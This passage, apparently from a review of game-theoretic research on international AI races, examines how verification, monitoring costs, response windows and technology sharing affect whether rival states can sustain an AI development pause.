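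The outcome therefore depends on how large national leaders believe L to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that it is rising, citing the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, the Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries, and the government safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence that concern has spread but weak evidence about L, because a government can found an institute at little cost while valuing a lead over its rival far more than it fears an accident. Roussel and colleagues also treat each nation as a single actor, though they acknowledge that a ruling party facing an election may put short-term advantage first.

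### The trust dilemma and its assumptions

*The Manhattan Trap* derives a stag hunt from the same assumptions used to justify racing. It accepts that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. A rival would then have reason to attack the project before completion. A system able to defeat a superpower would be just as much a threat to its makers if they lost control of it, and whoever controlled it could overthrow their own government. These dangers grow with the military advantage that motivates the race.

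In the paper's illustrative payoffs, which are chosen to fit its argument, a state gets 10 if both states hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same. This is why the authors expect imperfect checks to be enough.

In one example from the paper, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States abstains, which it considers equally bad, so it builds. The paper uses the example to show why a security-minded state might risk human survival, but the example also implies that the same government would abstain if inspections reduced the 20 per cent to below 10.

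This works because the government in the example wants only to be safe. The paper takes that assumption, which scholars of international relations call defensive realism, from the people it criticises, who say that America must race to protect itself. A government that also wanted to dominate would value winning itself, and might build even if it were certain that China would not. The paper is also optimistic about detection, since it expects a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres that satellites can see. It acknowledges that training spread over many sites, or more efficient algorithms, would make detection harder.

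### Can one careful state make the race safe?

Three RAND researchers, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), use a simpler model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can substitute for human thought in most economic and military tasks. In the model, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm h. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is below one half.

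Accelerating alone therefore gains a country

a = (0.5 − x) × (first-mover payoff − second-mover payoff)

before subtracting the harm. If a exceeds h, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If h exceeds a, it is a coordination game like the stag hunt. For example, let the first mover get 10 and the second 4, with x = 0.3. Then a = 1.2, so a shared harm of 1 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a shared harm of 2 does not.

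In the coordination game, the confidence a country needs in its rival's restraint is a/h, which is 60 per cent when h = 2 and 10 per cent when h = 12. The ratio never reaches zero, however large the harm, so a country that believes its rival will accelerate always accelerates too, and this model has no equivalent of Safe Harmony.

The difference comes from one assumption. Abraham and colleagues impose the whole harm as soon as either country accelerates, so a country that holds back alone prevents none of it. Roussel and colleagues make the danger depend on who wins, so a careful state can prevent the reckless state's accident by winning. Their assumption fits better if the danger comes from the first superintelligence, because a cautious winner can prevent it. If the danger comes from war, or from dangerous systems that a laggard releases along the way, Abraham and colleagues' assumption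 fits better, and states need some assurance about each other's restraint however much they fear the danger.

The RAND researchers also model a repeated game in which AGI can arrive in any round and ends the game when it does. Until then, both countries collect returns from ordinary AI progress. Suppose each country picks one pace and keeps to it, and a exceeds h, so that AGI by itself would tempt both to accelerate. Mutual restraint is then stable only if it earns a country more from ordinary progress than accelerating unilaterally would, by at least (a − h) × q/(1 − q), where q is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. When q rises from 10 to 50 per cent, this required margin grows ninefold. An agreement that holds while AGI seems remote could therefore fail as AGI approaches, even if inspections are just as effective.

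Restraint is easier to sustain if the countries can also punish each other, but Abraham and colleagues point out that punishment requires some way of detecting violations. Root, also writing for RAND, finds that repetition makes the rivalry worse. He starts with mutual sabotage, then adds repeated play, "wonder weapons" that might follow an AGI breakthrough, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete. Cooperation becomes possible when he includes the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) and proliferation. The RAND papers differ on whether repetition helps, but in both, a large enough shared danger makes restraint possible.

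### How fast detection has to be

None of these models contains a variable for how well an inspectorate works. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) comes closer. It proposes processors attached to AI chips that could prove what the chips had done or stop them from breaking agreed rules, and examines whether a treaty built on such processors would last.

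Continued cooperation is worth 1 in their model. Winning a race is worth u, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. A race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and if it does not, the party that cheated first wins with probability v. Cheating does not pay if:

u × (1 − d) × v < 1

With u = 1.5 and d = 0.1, the agreement is stable as long as v stays below 0.74. Verification lowers v by helping the rival discover cheating sooner. If the rival discovers it at once and responds, the two race on nearly equal terms and v is close to one half. Later discovery gives the cheater a bigger lead and raises v.

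The inequality also implies that fast detection cannot always deter cheating. A cheater who is discovered instantly still has an even chance of winning the race, so if u is above about 2.2 (still with d = 0.1), cheating is the better choice however good the inspectors are. An agreement needs no detection if d exceeds 1 − 1/u, because cheating is then worse than complying even if the cheater is sure to win. At u = 1.5, that requires a catastrophe risk above about 33 per cent. The paper gives this limit as 1/u, which appears to be a slip. With u = 5 and d = 0.3, the agreement would be stable under that rule, yet a cheater certain to win the race would expect 3.5 from cheating and only 1 from complying.

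The result therefore depends mostly on the choice of u. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise between two kinds of states. The value of u is near 1 for states that care little for gains beyond what they already hold, and between 2 and 10 for states that value extra territory and resources in proportion to the amount. With a catastrophe risk of 10 per cent, no inspectorate could make the agreement stable over most of that second range. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. Counting defeat as better than catastrophe would make cheating more attractive, especially when the risk of catastrophe is low.

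The same inequality determines whether a leader would sign. Aarne and Petrie say that a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning might still join. With u = 1.5 and d = 0.1, it would narrowly refuse, because racing is worth 1.08. It would accept if the laggard offered concessions, or if it raised its estimate of d, the risk of catastrophe, to 0.2, which lowers the value of racing to 0.96.

Checking and enforcing also fail differently. If the parties only check what chips do, every party keeps unrestricted computing power and can immediately use it for forbidden work once someone is caught cheating. If the chips enforce the rules themselves, this sudden race is less likely, but a state that secretly finds a way round the controls competes against rivals whose chips are still restricted, so its v could be much higher.

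### Knowing a rival's strength and knowing whether it complies

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each deciding how far to skimp on safety in order to finish sooner. In the model, additional teams and greater enmity between them can make disaster more likely. The danger also increases as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own.

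A team that does not know how it compares with its rivals has to choose its precautions for an average race. If it learns that a rival is level with it, it may be able to win by cutting safety slightly, and the rival can make the same calculation.

Learning that it is well ahead, however, could persuade a state to slow down. In Roussel and colleagues' model with L = 2, a leader with a gap of 0.2 pauses whatever its rival does, while a state in an even contest needs 79 per cent confidence in its rival. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) qualifies the earlier warning in this direction, and Abraham and colleagues cite it among studies of how changing what rivals know can promote cooperation.

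All this concerns knowledge of a rival's capability, whereas a restraint agreement depends on knowledge of its compliance. An inspector who certifies that a data centre trained no model above the agreed limit tells the rival that the agreement is holding. An inspector who also reports how many advanced chips the centre has, and how efficient its training methods are, tells the rival whether a sprint might succeed. In the Trust world, a state pauses because of the certificate. The extra detail may help or harm, depending on how close the contest is. Armstrong and colleagues' result is thus a reason to prefer verification methods that report only whether a party complied, rather than an argument against verification itself.

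Keeping capabilities secret is not always safe either. The EA Forum reference entry *AI race* warns that teams that come to believe ignorance is safer may adopt a culture of secrecy that makes it harder to build trust between them.

### Sharing technology with the laggard

Inspection can keep a laggard out of a race, and so can making it more rewarding to stay out. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, studies a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offers states civilian nuclear help in exchange for a promise not to build nuclear weapons.

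Paying the laggard in money rather than technology creates a problem of trust in both directions. If the leader pays a lump sum, the laggard can take the money and resume the race. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop once the laggard can no longer catch up. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the deal.

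When the rewards of winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor so large that the laggard cannot threaten a race. When modest AI advances bring little benefit, however, a laggard that is far enough behind can be persuaded not to compete.

Such a bargain directly addresses Subversion. In the example above, the laggard expects 0.12 from pausing and 0.21 from racing, so an inducement worth about 0.09 of a safe win would keep it out of the race. The leader's expected payoff would rise by 0.37, from 0.51 to 0.88, which would more than cover the inducement, provided that sharing did not narrow the gap much. Critics of civilian nuclear assistance raise a related worry, that it has helped weapons technology to spread.

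Stafford and Trager extend the model to imperfect monitoring and find that the bargain can still hold. One reason they give is that a leader can hide its discoveries only by not selling products based on them, which costs it money. The leader still has to worry that the laggard is secretly working on the forbidden technology, so the parties still need verification, though sharing lowers the quality they need.

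### Paying to prove good intentions

A state might instead try to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them even if it could. The aim is to avert a preventive war, and the restraint applies to using AI, not building it. But a state that feared domination less would also have less reason to race.

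A promise convinces only if a state with bad intentions would not make it. Patell and Guest sort costly signals by when the cost falls and whether later conduct changes it:

| Signal | Cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | paid now, whatever happens later | mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | paid later, whatever happens | maintaining a foreign base |
| Tied hands | paid later, only if the promise is broken | a public vow |
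| Reducible cost | paid now, recovered if the promise is kept | assets held in escrow |

Sunk and instalment costs are poor at distinguishing peaceful states from aggressive ones here. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack while it builds its advantage, so it will bear these costs too. Tied hands and escrow change what a state gains by breaking its word, but the penalty has to exceed the value of dominating the world. A state that already dominates may not care about its reputation, and if AI has made it vastly richer, it may not miss the escrowed money. A present government also cannot guarantee its successors' intentions.

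These objections are strongest when everyone is certain that America will gain overwhelming power. A modest signal might lower adversaries' fear enough to prevent an attack if they doubt that such power is possible, that America will get it, or that it would be used against them.

Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", by which a state makes the feared action impossible, for instance by building only AI systems that lack the necessary capabilities or reliably refuse to help. Such a guarantee would remove an adversary's fear, but only if the adversary knew that every American system it had heard of was limited in this way and that no others existed. Ruling out a secret system might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States, so even the strongest substitute for inspection could require extensive inspection.

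## A solved model of an AI pause: monitoring cost and time to respond

The models in the previous section leave out the cost of inspection. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* includes it, along with the time a country has to react once its rival starts cheating. With both in the model, Gan can calculate how long two countries would have reason to keep a pause. The resulting dates depend on numbers Gan had to choose, so it matters how sensitive the dates are to those choices.

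### Why a six-month lead lasts a year

The model has a leader and a follower. The leader is entering a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the software engineering that AI research needs and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes the leader 18 months. The follower is six months behind.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning the knowledge it picks up from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

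Suppose the leader halts. If the follower kept up its initial speed, it would draw level in six months. It cannot, because there is less and less left to copy. In a simplified version of the model, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, diffusion supplies about 80 per cent of its progress at first. Once it has closed half the gap, diffusion has halved and the follower is moving at 60 per cent of its initial speed. Just before it draws level, it is moving at 20 per cent. The whole catch-up takes 12 months. If u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts, then:

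catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

The ratio is 2 when u is about 3.9, which is where the 80 per cent comes from.

Gan's 12-month figure comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, in which the AI Futures Project put the American lead over China at four to eight months. The project guessed that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and algorithms. Gan calculated how much of the follower's progress would have to come from diffusion for both estimates to hold, and got 94 per cent for a four-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month lead. The full model, in which research speeds up over time, gives 81 per cent for a six-month lead. It also implies that the follower's own research is only as strong as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would support, which seems low for a serious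 rival.

A leader that pauses alone therefore has at most 12 months before the follower overtakes it. In Gan's simulations, such a pause lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 per cent to 29 per cent. A mutual pause of the same length lowers it to 27 per cent, but a mutual pause can last longer, and the risk falls to 7 per cent after 24 months and 2.3 per cent after 36. These figures assume that the first country to finish the takeoff period somehow ends the danger from the other country. Without that assumption, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause is 79 per cent.

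### Two limits on monitoring

The game itself uses milder risks, which Gan chose for illustration. Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and two countries that race, or that both pause, each expect half the control. Pausing to the end costs 0.2 and active development costs 0.8. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both do. The four payoffs follow:

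- Mutual restraint: C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- Cheating unanswered: T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- Mutual racing: R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- Waiting while the rival races: S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Each country's payoff is thus 1.5 higher under cooperation than under racing. Lower risk accounts for 0.9 of this and avoided development costs for 0.6.

The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, which the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, each country pays ηm in advance, where η is the cost of one unit of monitoring, and then decides whether to pause or to advance in secret. If a country cheats, inspectors produce an average of m findings a month. A finding is useful to the other country only if it arrives within w months, the response window. If one does, that country restarts its own development and both get the payoff R. If none does,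 the cheater gets T.

Findings arrive at random, so the chance that a cheater gets through the whole window undetected is e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if the gamble is worth no more than complying:

e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C

Subtracting R from both sides and taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters:

m ≥ ln((T − R)/(C − R)) / w

With Gan's payoffs, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. At the start of the pause, the follower's window is its full 12-month catch-up time, so m must be at least 0.383/12, or 0.0319 findings a month.

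The other limit comes from the participation condition. A country signs only if C − ηm is at least R, so it will accept at most:

m ≤ (C − R)/η

Gan sets η at 27, which makes the limit 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. An agreement is possible at the start because the starting value of 0.0319 is below this limit, but the fee is already 0.86, more than half of what cooperation is worth.

The fee does not appear in the deterrence condition, because a country pays it in advance whether it then complies or cheats. Future fees weakened deterrence in the repeated game described earlier, but Gan's game has only one round of decisions and so no future fees.

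Setting the two limits equal gives the shortest response window in which an agreement can work:

critical window = η × ln((T − R)/(C − R)) / (C − R) = 27 × 0.383/1.5 = 6.89 months

If the injured country has less time than this to respond, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating costs more than either country gains from the agreement.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

While both sides honor the pause, neither country's AI improves, so the gap between them stays the same. But both continue to install chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause therefore has the same gap to close as on the first day, but can do research twice as fast.

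The follower's catch-up time falls by less than half, from 12 months to 8.6, because most of the early catch-up comes from diffusion, which does not depend on the follower's compute. But the window keeps shrinking, and monitoring has to intensify in proportion.

| Month of the pause | Follower's window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Fee | Gain left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
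| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The window passes the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay them. An outside observer comparing the two countries' best models would see no change over those 19 months. Gan concludes that the visible lead is a poor guide to how long an agreement can last.

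If compute did not grow, the window would not shrink. This matters for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, whose pause is meant to last five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* lists joint control over the supply of new chips as the plan's first element, and countries with that control could make the window shrink more slowly by limiting the supply. Gan takes compute growth as given and does not examine this option.

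### What cheaper monitoring and faster responses are worth

The last date on which countries can sustain cooperation depends heavily on the unit cost of monitoring. The next table also shows the effect of a delay between the finding of a violation and the injured country resuming its own development.

| Unit cost (η) | Critical window (months) | Last date, no delay | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
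|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 (half) | 3.45 | month 31.8 | month 30.6 | month 25.4 |
| 27 (baseline) | 6.89 | month 18.9 | month 14.8 | month 10.9 |
| 54 (double) | 13.79 | never | never | never |

If monitoring costs twice the baseline, the critical window is longer than the 12 months available on the first day, so the countries never sign. The break-even cost is 47, about 74 per cent above the baseline.

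At half the cost, the game stops applying at month 31.8, but the agreement does not collapse then. From that month on, the time left in the proposed 36-month pause is shorter than the follower's catch-up time, so a cheater could no longer overtake the leader before the leader restarted on schedule.

At the baseline, a one-month delay in responding shortens the agreement by about four months. The window shrinks by about a quarter of a month for each month of the pause, so losing a month of it brings the critical point four months sooner. Governments can shorten this delay without inspecting anyone, for instance by keeping a paused training project ready to resume, though this would also help a government that wanted to cheat.

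### Deterred does not mean prevented

At the deterrence threshold, a secret advance would still succeed about 68 per cent of the time. Inspectors would take 31 months on average to find it and would have only a 32 per cent chance of finding it within 12 months. This is enough to deter cheating because a cheater who succeeds gains 0.7 over complying, while one who is caught loses 1.5.

A defence ministry might reasonably want a lower chance of a successful breakout. Keeping that chance below β requires m to be at least ln(1/β)/w. At the start of the pause, a 10 per cent limit requires 0.192 findings a month, six times the deterrence threshold. The fee would be 5.2, but cooperation is worth only 1.5. If the countries spent all of that 1.5 on monitoring, a breakout would still have a 51 per cent chance of success. To reduce the chance to 10 per cent with the same spending, the unit cost of monitoring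 would have to fall from 27 to about 7.8.

The baseline agreement works only for governments that care about their rival's incentives and can tolerate poor odds of catching it cheating. A government that suspects its rival values dominance more than Gan assumes would want a larger margin, and the model's dates would be too optimistic for it.

### Signing does not guarantee compliance

Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium after both countries have signed and paid. If each expects the other to cheat, each does better by cheating, because a country that complies while its rival advances gets at most R, and gets that only if a finding arrives in time. The two limits establish that compliance can be an equilibrium, but Gan says explicitly that the result does not select it.

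The problem is worst at the cheapest level of monitoring that deters cheating. A country that is sure its rival will comply gets the same payoff, 2.5, whether it complies or cheats, so with any doubt it does better to cheat. The agreement therefore holds only if each country trusts the other completely, even though verification was supposed to replace that trust.

With more monitoring, a country can be less sure of its rival and still do better by complying. Suppose both countries have a 12-month window and pay for 0.045 findings a month, about 40 per cent more than the minimum. By Gan's formulas, a country that believes its rival will comply now expects 2.28 from cheating and 2.5 from complying, before the fee. If it believes its rival will cheat, it expects 1.0 from cheating and 0.77 from complying. It therefore complies as long as it thinks its rival is at least 52 per cent likely to do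 so. The game is again a stag hunt, but the monitoring fee of 1.2 leaves each country only 0.3 better off than in the race. At the participation limit, where the countries gain nothing by signing, the required confidence falls to 36 per cent.

Gan's month 18.9 therefore applies to governments that already expect each other to comply. Governments that need reassurance as well as deterrence would have to spend more from the start and would reach their limit earlier.

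### Rivals of nearly equal strength

In the main example, the follower depends heavily on the leader. When Gan keeps the six-month lag but gives the follower more research capacity of its own, the agreement becomes much harder to sustain.

| Diffusion's share of the follower's initial progress | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last date |
|---|---|---|
| 81% (baseline) | 12.0 | month 18.9 |
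| 61% | 9.1 | month 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | month 2.5 |
| none | 6.0 | never |
| none, with compute equal to the leader's | 4.4 | never |

A follower's own research does not slow down as the follower catches up, and it benefits from every new chip. Deterring a follower with as much compute as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Cheaper monitoring matters most in such cases. If monitoring costs half the baseline, the critical window is 3.45 months, so an agreement with this follower becomes possible at the start.

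When two countries have equal AI, the one that cheats is ahead immediately, so Gan has to choose how large a lead counts as decisive. If it is the progress a full-speed project makes in the first six months of the takeoff period, no agreement is possible at the baseline cost. If it is the first 12 months' progress, cooperation can last until month 12.4. If a cheater must complete the whole takeoff period, cooperation can last until month 22.8.

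A lead therefore helps an agreement by giving the leader time to respond, but it can also hurt, because a leader that expects to win a race has less to offer its rival. If the leader would get 55 per cent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less by cooperating and the last date falls to month 10.8. At 60 per cent it falls to month 2.9. Gan does not link the size of the lead to the division of control, so the model does not show which effect is stronger. A wide gap made restraint harder in Roussel and colleagues' model for a similar reason.

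### Adding safety research to the terms

An agreement could commit both countries to the same safety research as well as to a pause. In the baseline, the follower's safety knowledge grows only half as fast as the leader's. If it matched the leader's throughout a 36-month mutual pause, the simulated chance of catastrophe would fall from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent, a cut of 32 per cent.

Gan applies the same proportional cut to the game, which lowers the risk under mutual restraint from 10 to 6.8 per cent and raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. A higher C makes cheating less tempting and gives both countries more to spend on monitoring, so the critical window shortens to 5.44 months and the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5. The benefit remains as long as checking the safety programme does not raise the unit cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

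The size of the extension depends on an awkward step, in which Gan applies the simulation's proportional reduction in risk to the game, where the starting risk is much higher. A reduction of 0.7 percentage points in the simulation therefore becomes 3.2 in the game. According to Gan, each percentage point adds about two months, so using the simulated 0.7 points would give an extension of about a month and a half instead of six and a half months. Gan presents the exercise as an illustration, and the effect has the same direction either way.

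Verifying the term could also be harder than verifying the pause. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult to tell safety research from capability research. It proposes that companies publish their safety work instead, so that any capability advance also reaches competitors. Between rival states, publication would speed up diffusion from the leader to the follower, which would shorten the response window.

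### Inputs that nobody has measured

The monitoring cost of 27 is invented, like the values of survival and control, and is not in any currency. It means only that monitoring an agreement at the start of the pause uses up a little over half of the gain from cooperating. Actual inspection budgets could not confirm or refute the number unless someone also estimated, in the same units, what the agreement was worth to each government.

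The rate of compute growth is easier to check. Gan's doubling time of six months looks short. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* put the growth of OpenAI's stock of compute at about 2.2 times a year, or a doubling every ten or eleven months, and argued that growth would slow as projects became larger. The newsletter *Weekly* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Epoch AI expected the world's 20 million AI chips to double in number roughly every nine months, though newer chips are usually also faster. Putting nine months into Gan's formula for equal rivals, with a 12-month decisive lead, moves the last date from month 12.4 to about month 17. If growth instead accelerated to a doubling every three months, Gan's main date would fall from month 18.9 to 10.9. Doubling the length of the takeoff period to 36 months moves the date by only about a week.

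The game leaves out the danger from accumulated chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that if a pause breaks down after years of building data centres, the race that follows will be faster and more dangerous than if nobody had paused. Unused algorithms could also accumulate, because under Plan A companies may go on inventing methods that the agreement then forbids them to use. The paper warns that a defector could gain a large advantage almost at once by using them. Gan's countries stop capability research altogether, so they build up no such stock. If a pause allowed that research to continue, the response window could be much shorter than Gan calculates.

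A more dangerous race can also strengthen an agreement, up to a point. If the risk of a mutual race rises from 40 to 50 per cent and nothing else changes, R falls to 0.7. Cooperation is then worth more, the critical window drops to 4.9 months and the pause can continue past month 24. But above 53 per cent, R falls below S. The injured country would then rather let the cheater win than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible and detecting cheating would not trigger a response.

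### An agreement that opens late

Gan finds this problem after replacing the game's illustrative risks with those of the simulated scenario, in which a full-speed race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe and a completed 36-month pause carries 2.3 per cent. At the start of the pause, the leader would prefer to keep waiting even if it caught the follower cheating, so no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and after 6.1 months the leader's threat to restart becomes credible. An agreement is then possible, but at the baseline cost only until month 10.4.

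The safety research that makes the threat credible takes place during the pause, so the two countries would have to restrain themselves for six months before deterrence could begin to work. Until then, something else, such as fear of the race itself, would have to keep them in the agreement.

With a lower estimate of the danger, the agreement fails for the opposite reason. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25 per cent risk, a race carries 28 per cent, and the threat to restart is credible from the first day. But cooperation is then worth so little that the countries can pay for adequate monitoring only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 at half the cost. The 18.9 months in the main example therefore depend on an intermediate estimate of the danger, at which a race is worth avoiding but the threat to start one is still credible. In Roussel and colleagues' model, verification also matters most at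 intermediate levels of fear, but the most frightened states pause even without it. Gan's game rules out a mutual pause without monitoring because it assumes that a player always gains more from cheating without a response than from mutual restraint.

### Is being overtaken decisive?

Gan points out that in the simulation the leader has not lost when the follower draws level, even though the response window ends at that point. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader stays paused for all 36 months, the follower overtakes. But it then has no one to copy from, and its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace. When the leader restarts on schedule, it still finishes the takeoff period first, at month 39.6.

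The model therefore applies where even a temporary lead is worth having, perhaps because the follower could use it for sabotage or coercion before the leader recovers. If only finishing first mattered, the follower in this example would have no reason to break out, and the agreement would have to guard mainly against the leader. Gan fixes the leader's window at 12 months. If that window instead shrinks as compute grows, in the same way as between equal rivals, it becomes the binding limit and the agreement lasts only until month 12.4.

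Inspectors in the model never accuse an innocent country, and their findings are public and undisputed. If a complying country instead faced a 10% risk that a false finding would restart the race, complying would be worth 2.35 instead of 2.5, the critical window would lengthen to 9.8 months, and the last date would come at about month 8. The disclosure cost, which Gan leaves out, would also reduce the gain from cooperating.

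The payoff C also assumes that the pause runs to its planned end. If both governments can calculate that their agreement will fail at month 19, cooperation is worth less to them at every earlier date, so the agreement may fail sooner. Gan does not solve a game in which the countries repeatedly renew the agreement, but suggests that renewal could help, because the prospect of future cooperation gives each side more to lose.

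### What each country could do without an agreement

Gan's companion papers use the same model of the takeoff period to examine restraint within one country, and their results affect how much an agreement is worth.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a laboratory that moves compute from its customers to safety research without slowing the development of its models. Doing this early in the takeoff period cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. A government could require it without losing any of its lead or inspecting anybody abroad. A race without an agreement would then be safer than the one Gan assumes, so countries would give up less to avoid it. For example, if the risk from a mutual race in the agreement game fell from 40 to 30 per cent, the critical window would rise from 6.89 to 10.3 months and the last date would fall to about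 month 6.

Slowing down is different because the foreign rival gains from it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. When they race, they complete the takeoff period in 18 months. A common rule that served their joint interest would extend it to 69 months and cut the risk from 75 to 6 per cent. A voluntary pledge to follow the rule would not hold, since each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. A government could impose the rule, but in the two-country model the follower would overtake the leader after about 13.6 months. The slowest constant pace that keeps the leader ahead leaves a 72 per cent chance of global catastrophe, most of it from the follower. Restraint among firms therefore cannot deliver most of its benefit until the governments have an agreement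 that each can check.

The value of a longer pause depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calls this a number "that nobody knows". In Gan's model, a rival catches up if a country falls more than 12 months behind its full-speed schedule. The country can stay within that limit and keep the monthly risk under a ceiling close to 1 per cent only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as the model assumes. A mutual pause relaxes the time limit, so it is worth most if safety research is slow but eventually works. If the research hardly works, the pause removes little risk and so justifies little spending on monitoring.

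## Models in which inspection exposes secrets

In Gan's model, the two countries pay for monitoring but lose nothing from what the monitors learn. In Coe and Vaynman's model (*Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, 2019), inspections are free, but an agreement fails when any inspection thorough enough to reassure one state would also reveal too much about the other.

In the model, one state, B, can arm itself, and another, A, can monitor it. (An extension in which both can arm gives similar results.) They bargain over disputed issues, such as territory or influence, worth 1 in each period. In each period, A either makes B an offer or takes a costly action that ends the bargaining, such as an invasion, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Coe and Vaynman treat all these actions alike and call them conflict. If A makes an offer, B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, whether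 to accept, and whether to invest in weapons.

An investment costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, everyone learns of the new weapons and B can demand better terms. If it fails, A still detects the attempt with probability τ. This probability is higher when B is open, because A then has inspectors, overflights or declarations besides its satellites, intercepted communications and spies.

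In the transparency–security trade-off, the access that lets A check whether B is complying may also help A defeat B in a conflict. Inspectors may locate targets, recruit sources or discover that B's forces are weaker than they look.

Without a deal, B never opens itself to inspection. Coe and Vaynman point out that B refuses in order to deny A an advantage in a conflict, not to hide its arming, which A already expects. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of cheating, though before the 2003 war senior American officials treated Iraq's refusals as proof of hidden weapons.

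### A deal without inspectors

Suppose B promises not to arm but stays closed, and A gives it better terms until it detects a violation. Such a deal is possible if and only if:

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × G ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. N is what B could expect once armed, and P is what B gets if A catches and punishes it. B gains N − P with probability λ, discounted by δ because the gain comes one period later, and loses k now.

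The left side is what B risks. G is the value the deal saves by avoiding conflict or wasteful arming, and it is the most A can add to P as a reward for compliance. B loses the reward if the investment succeeds, which reveals the cheating (probability λ), or if it fails and A detects the cheating (probability τ(1 − λ)).

In an invented example, δ = 0.9 and the disputed issues are worth 10 over time. Without a deal, a conflict leaves A with 5 and B with 4 and destroys 1, so G = 1 and P = 4. An investment costs B 0.2 and succeeds one time in ten, and once armed, B could expect 9. The temptation is 0.09 × 5 − 0.2 = 0.25. If A cannot see B's weapons programme at all, B risks only 0.09, less than the temptation, so it cheats and there is no deal. If A could detect about 20 per cent of attempts by its own means, a deal would hold without inspectors.

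A state needs closer monitoring if it can arm quickly or if its new weapons would shift the balance of power more. Coe and Vaynman's example is a state proficient in nuclear technology. A limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few secret warheads would shift the balance less when a hundred are already allowed.

### When no level of openness works

If A cannot see enough from outside, B can open itself to inspection. The inequality above must then hold with the higher τ and with payoffs that reflect A's advantage in a conflict with B once B is open to inspection.

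Both states must also prefer the deal to abandoning it. A could attack while B is open, and B could expel the inspectors and arm. If A* is what A would get from attacking an open B, the condition is:

A* + λN + (1 − λ)P − k/δ ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

P is B's payoff when it is closed and the deal has ended. The terms after A* are B's payoff from expelling the inspectors, and the right side is the total to be divided. If the two alternatives add up to more than that total, no division can keep both states in the deal.

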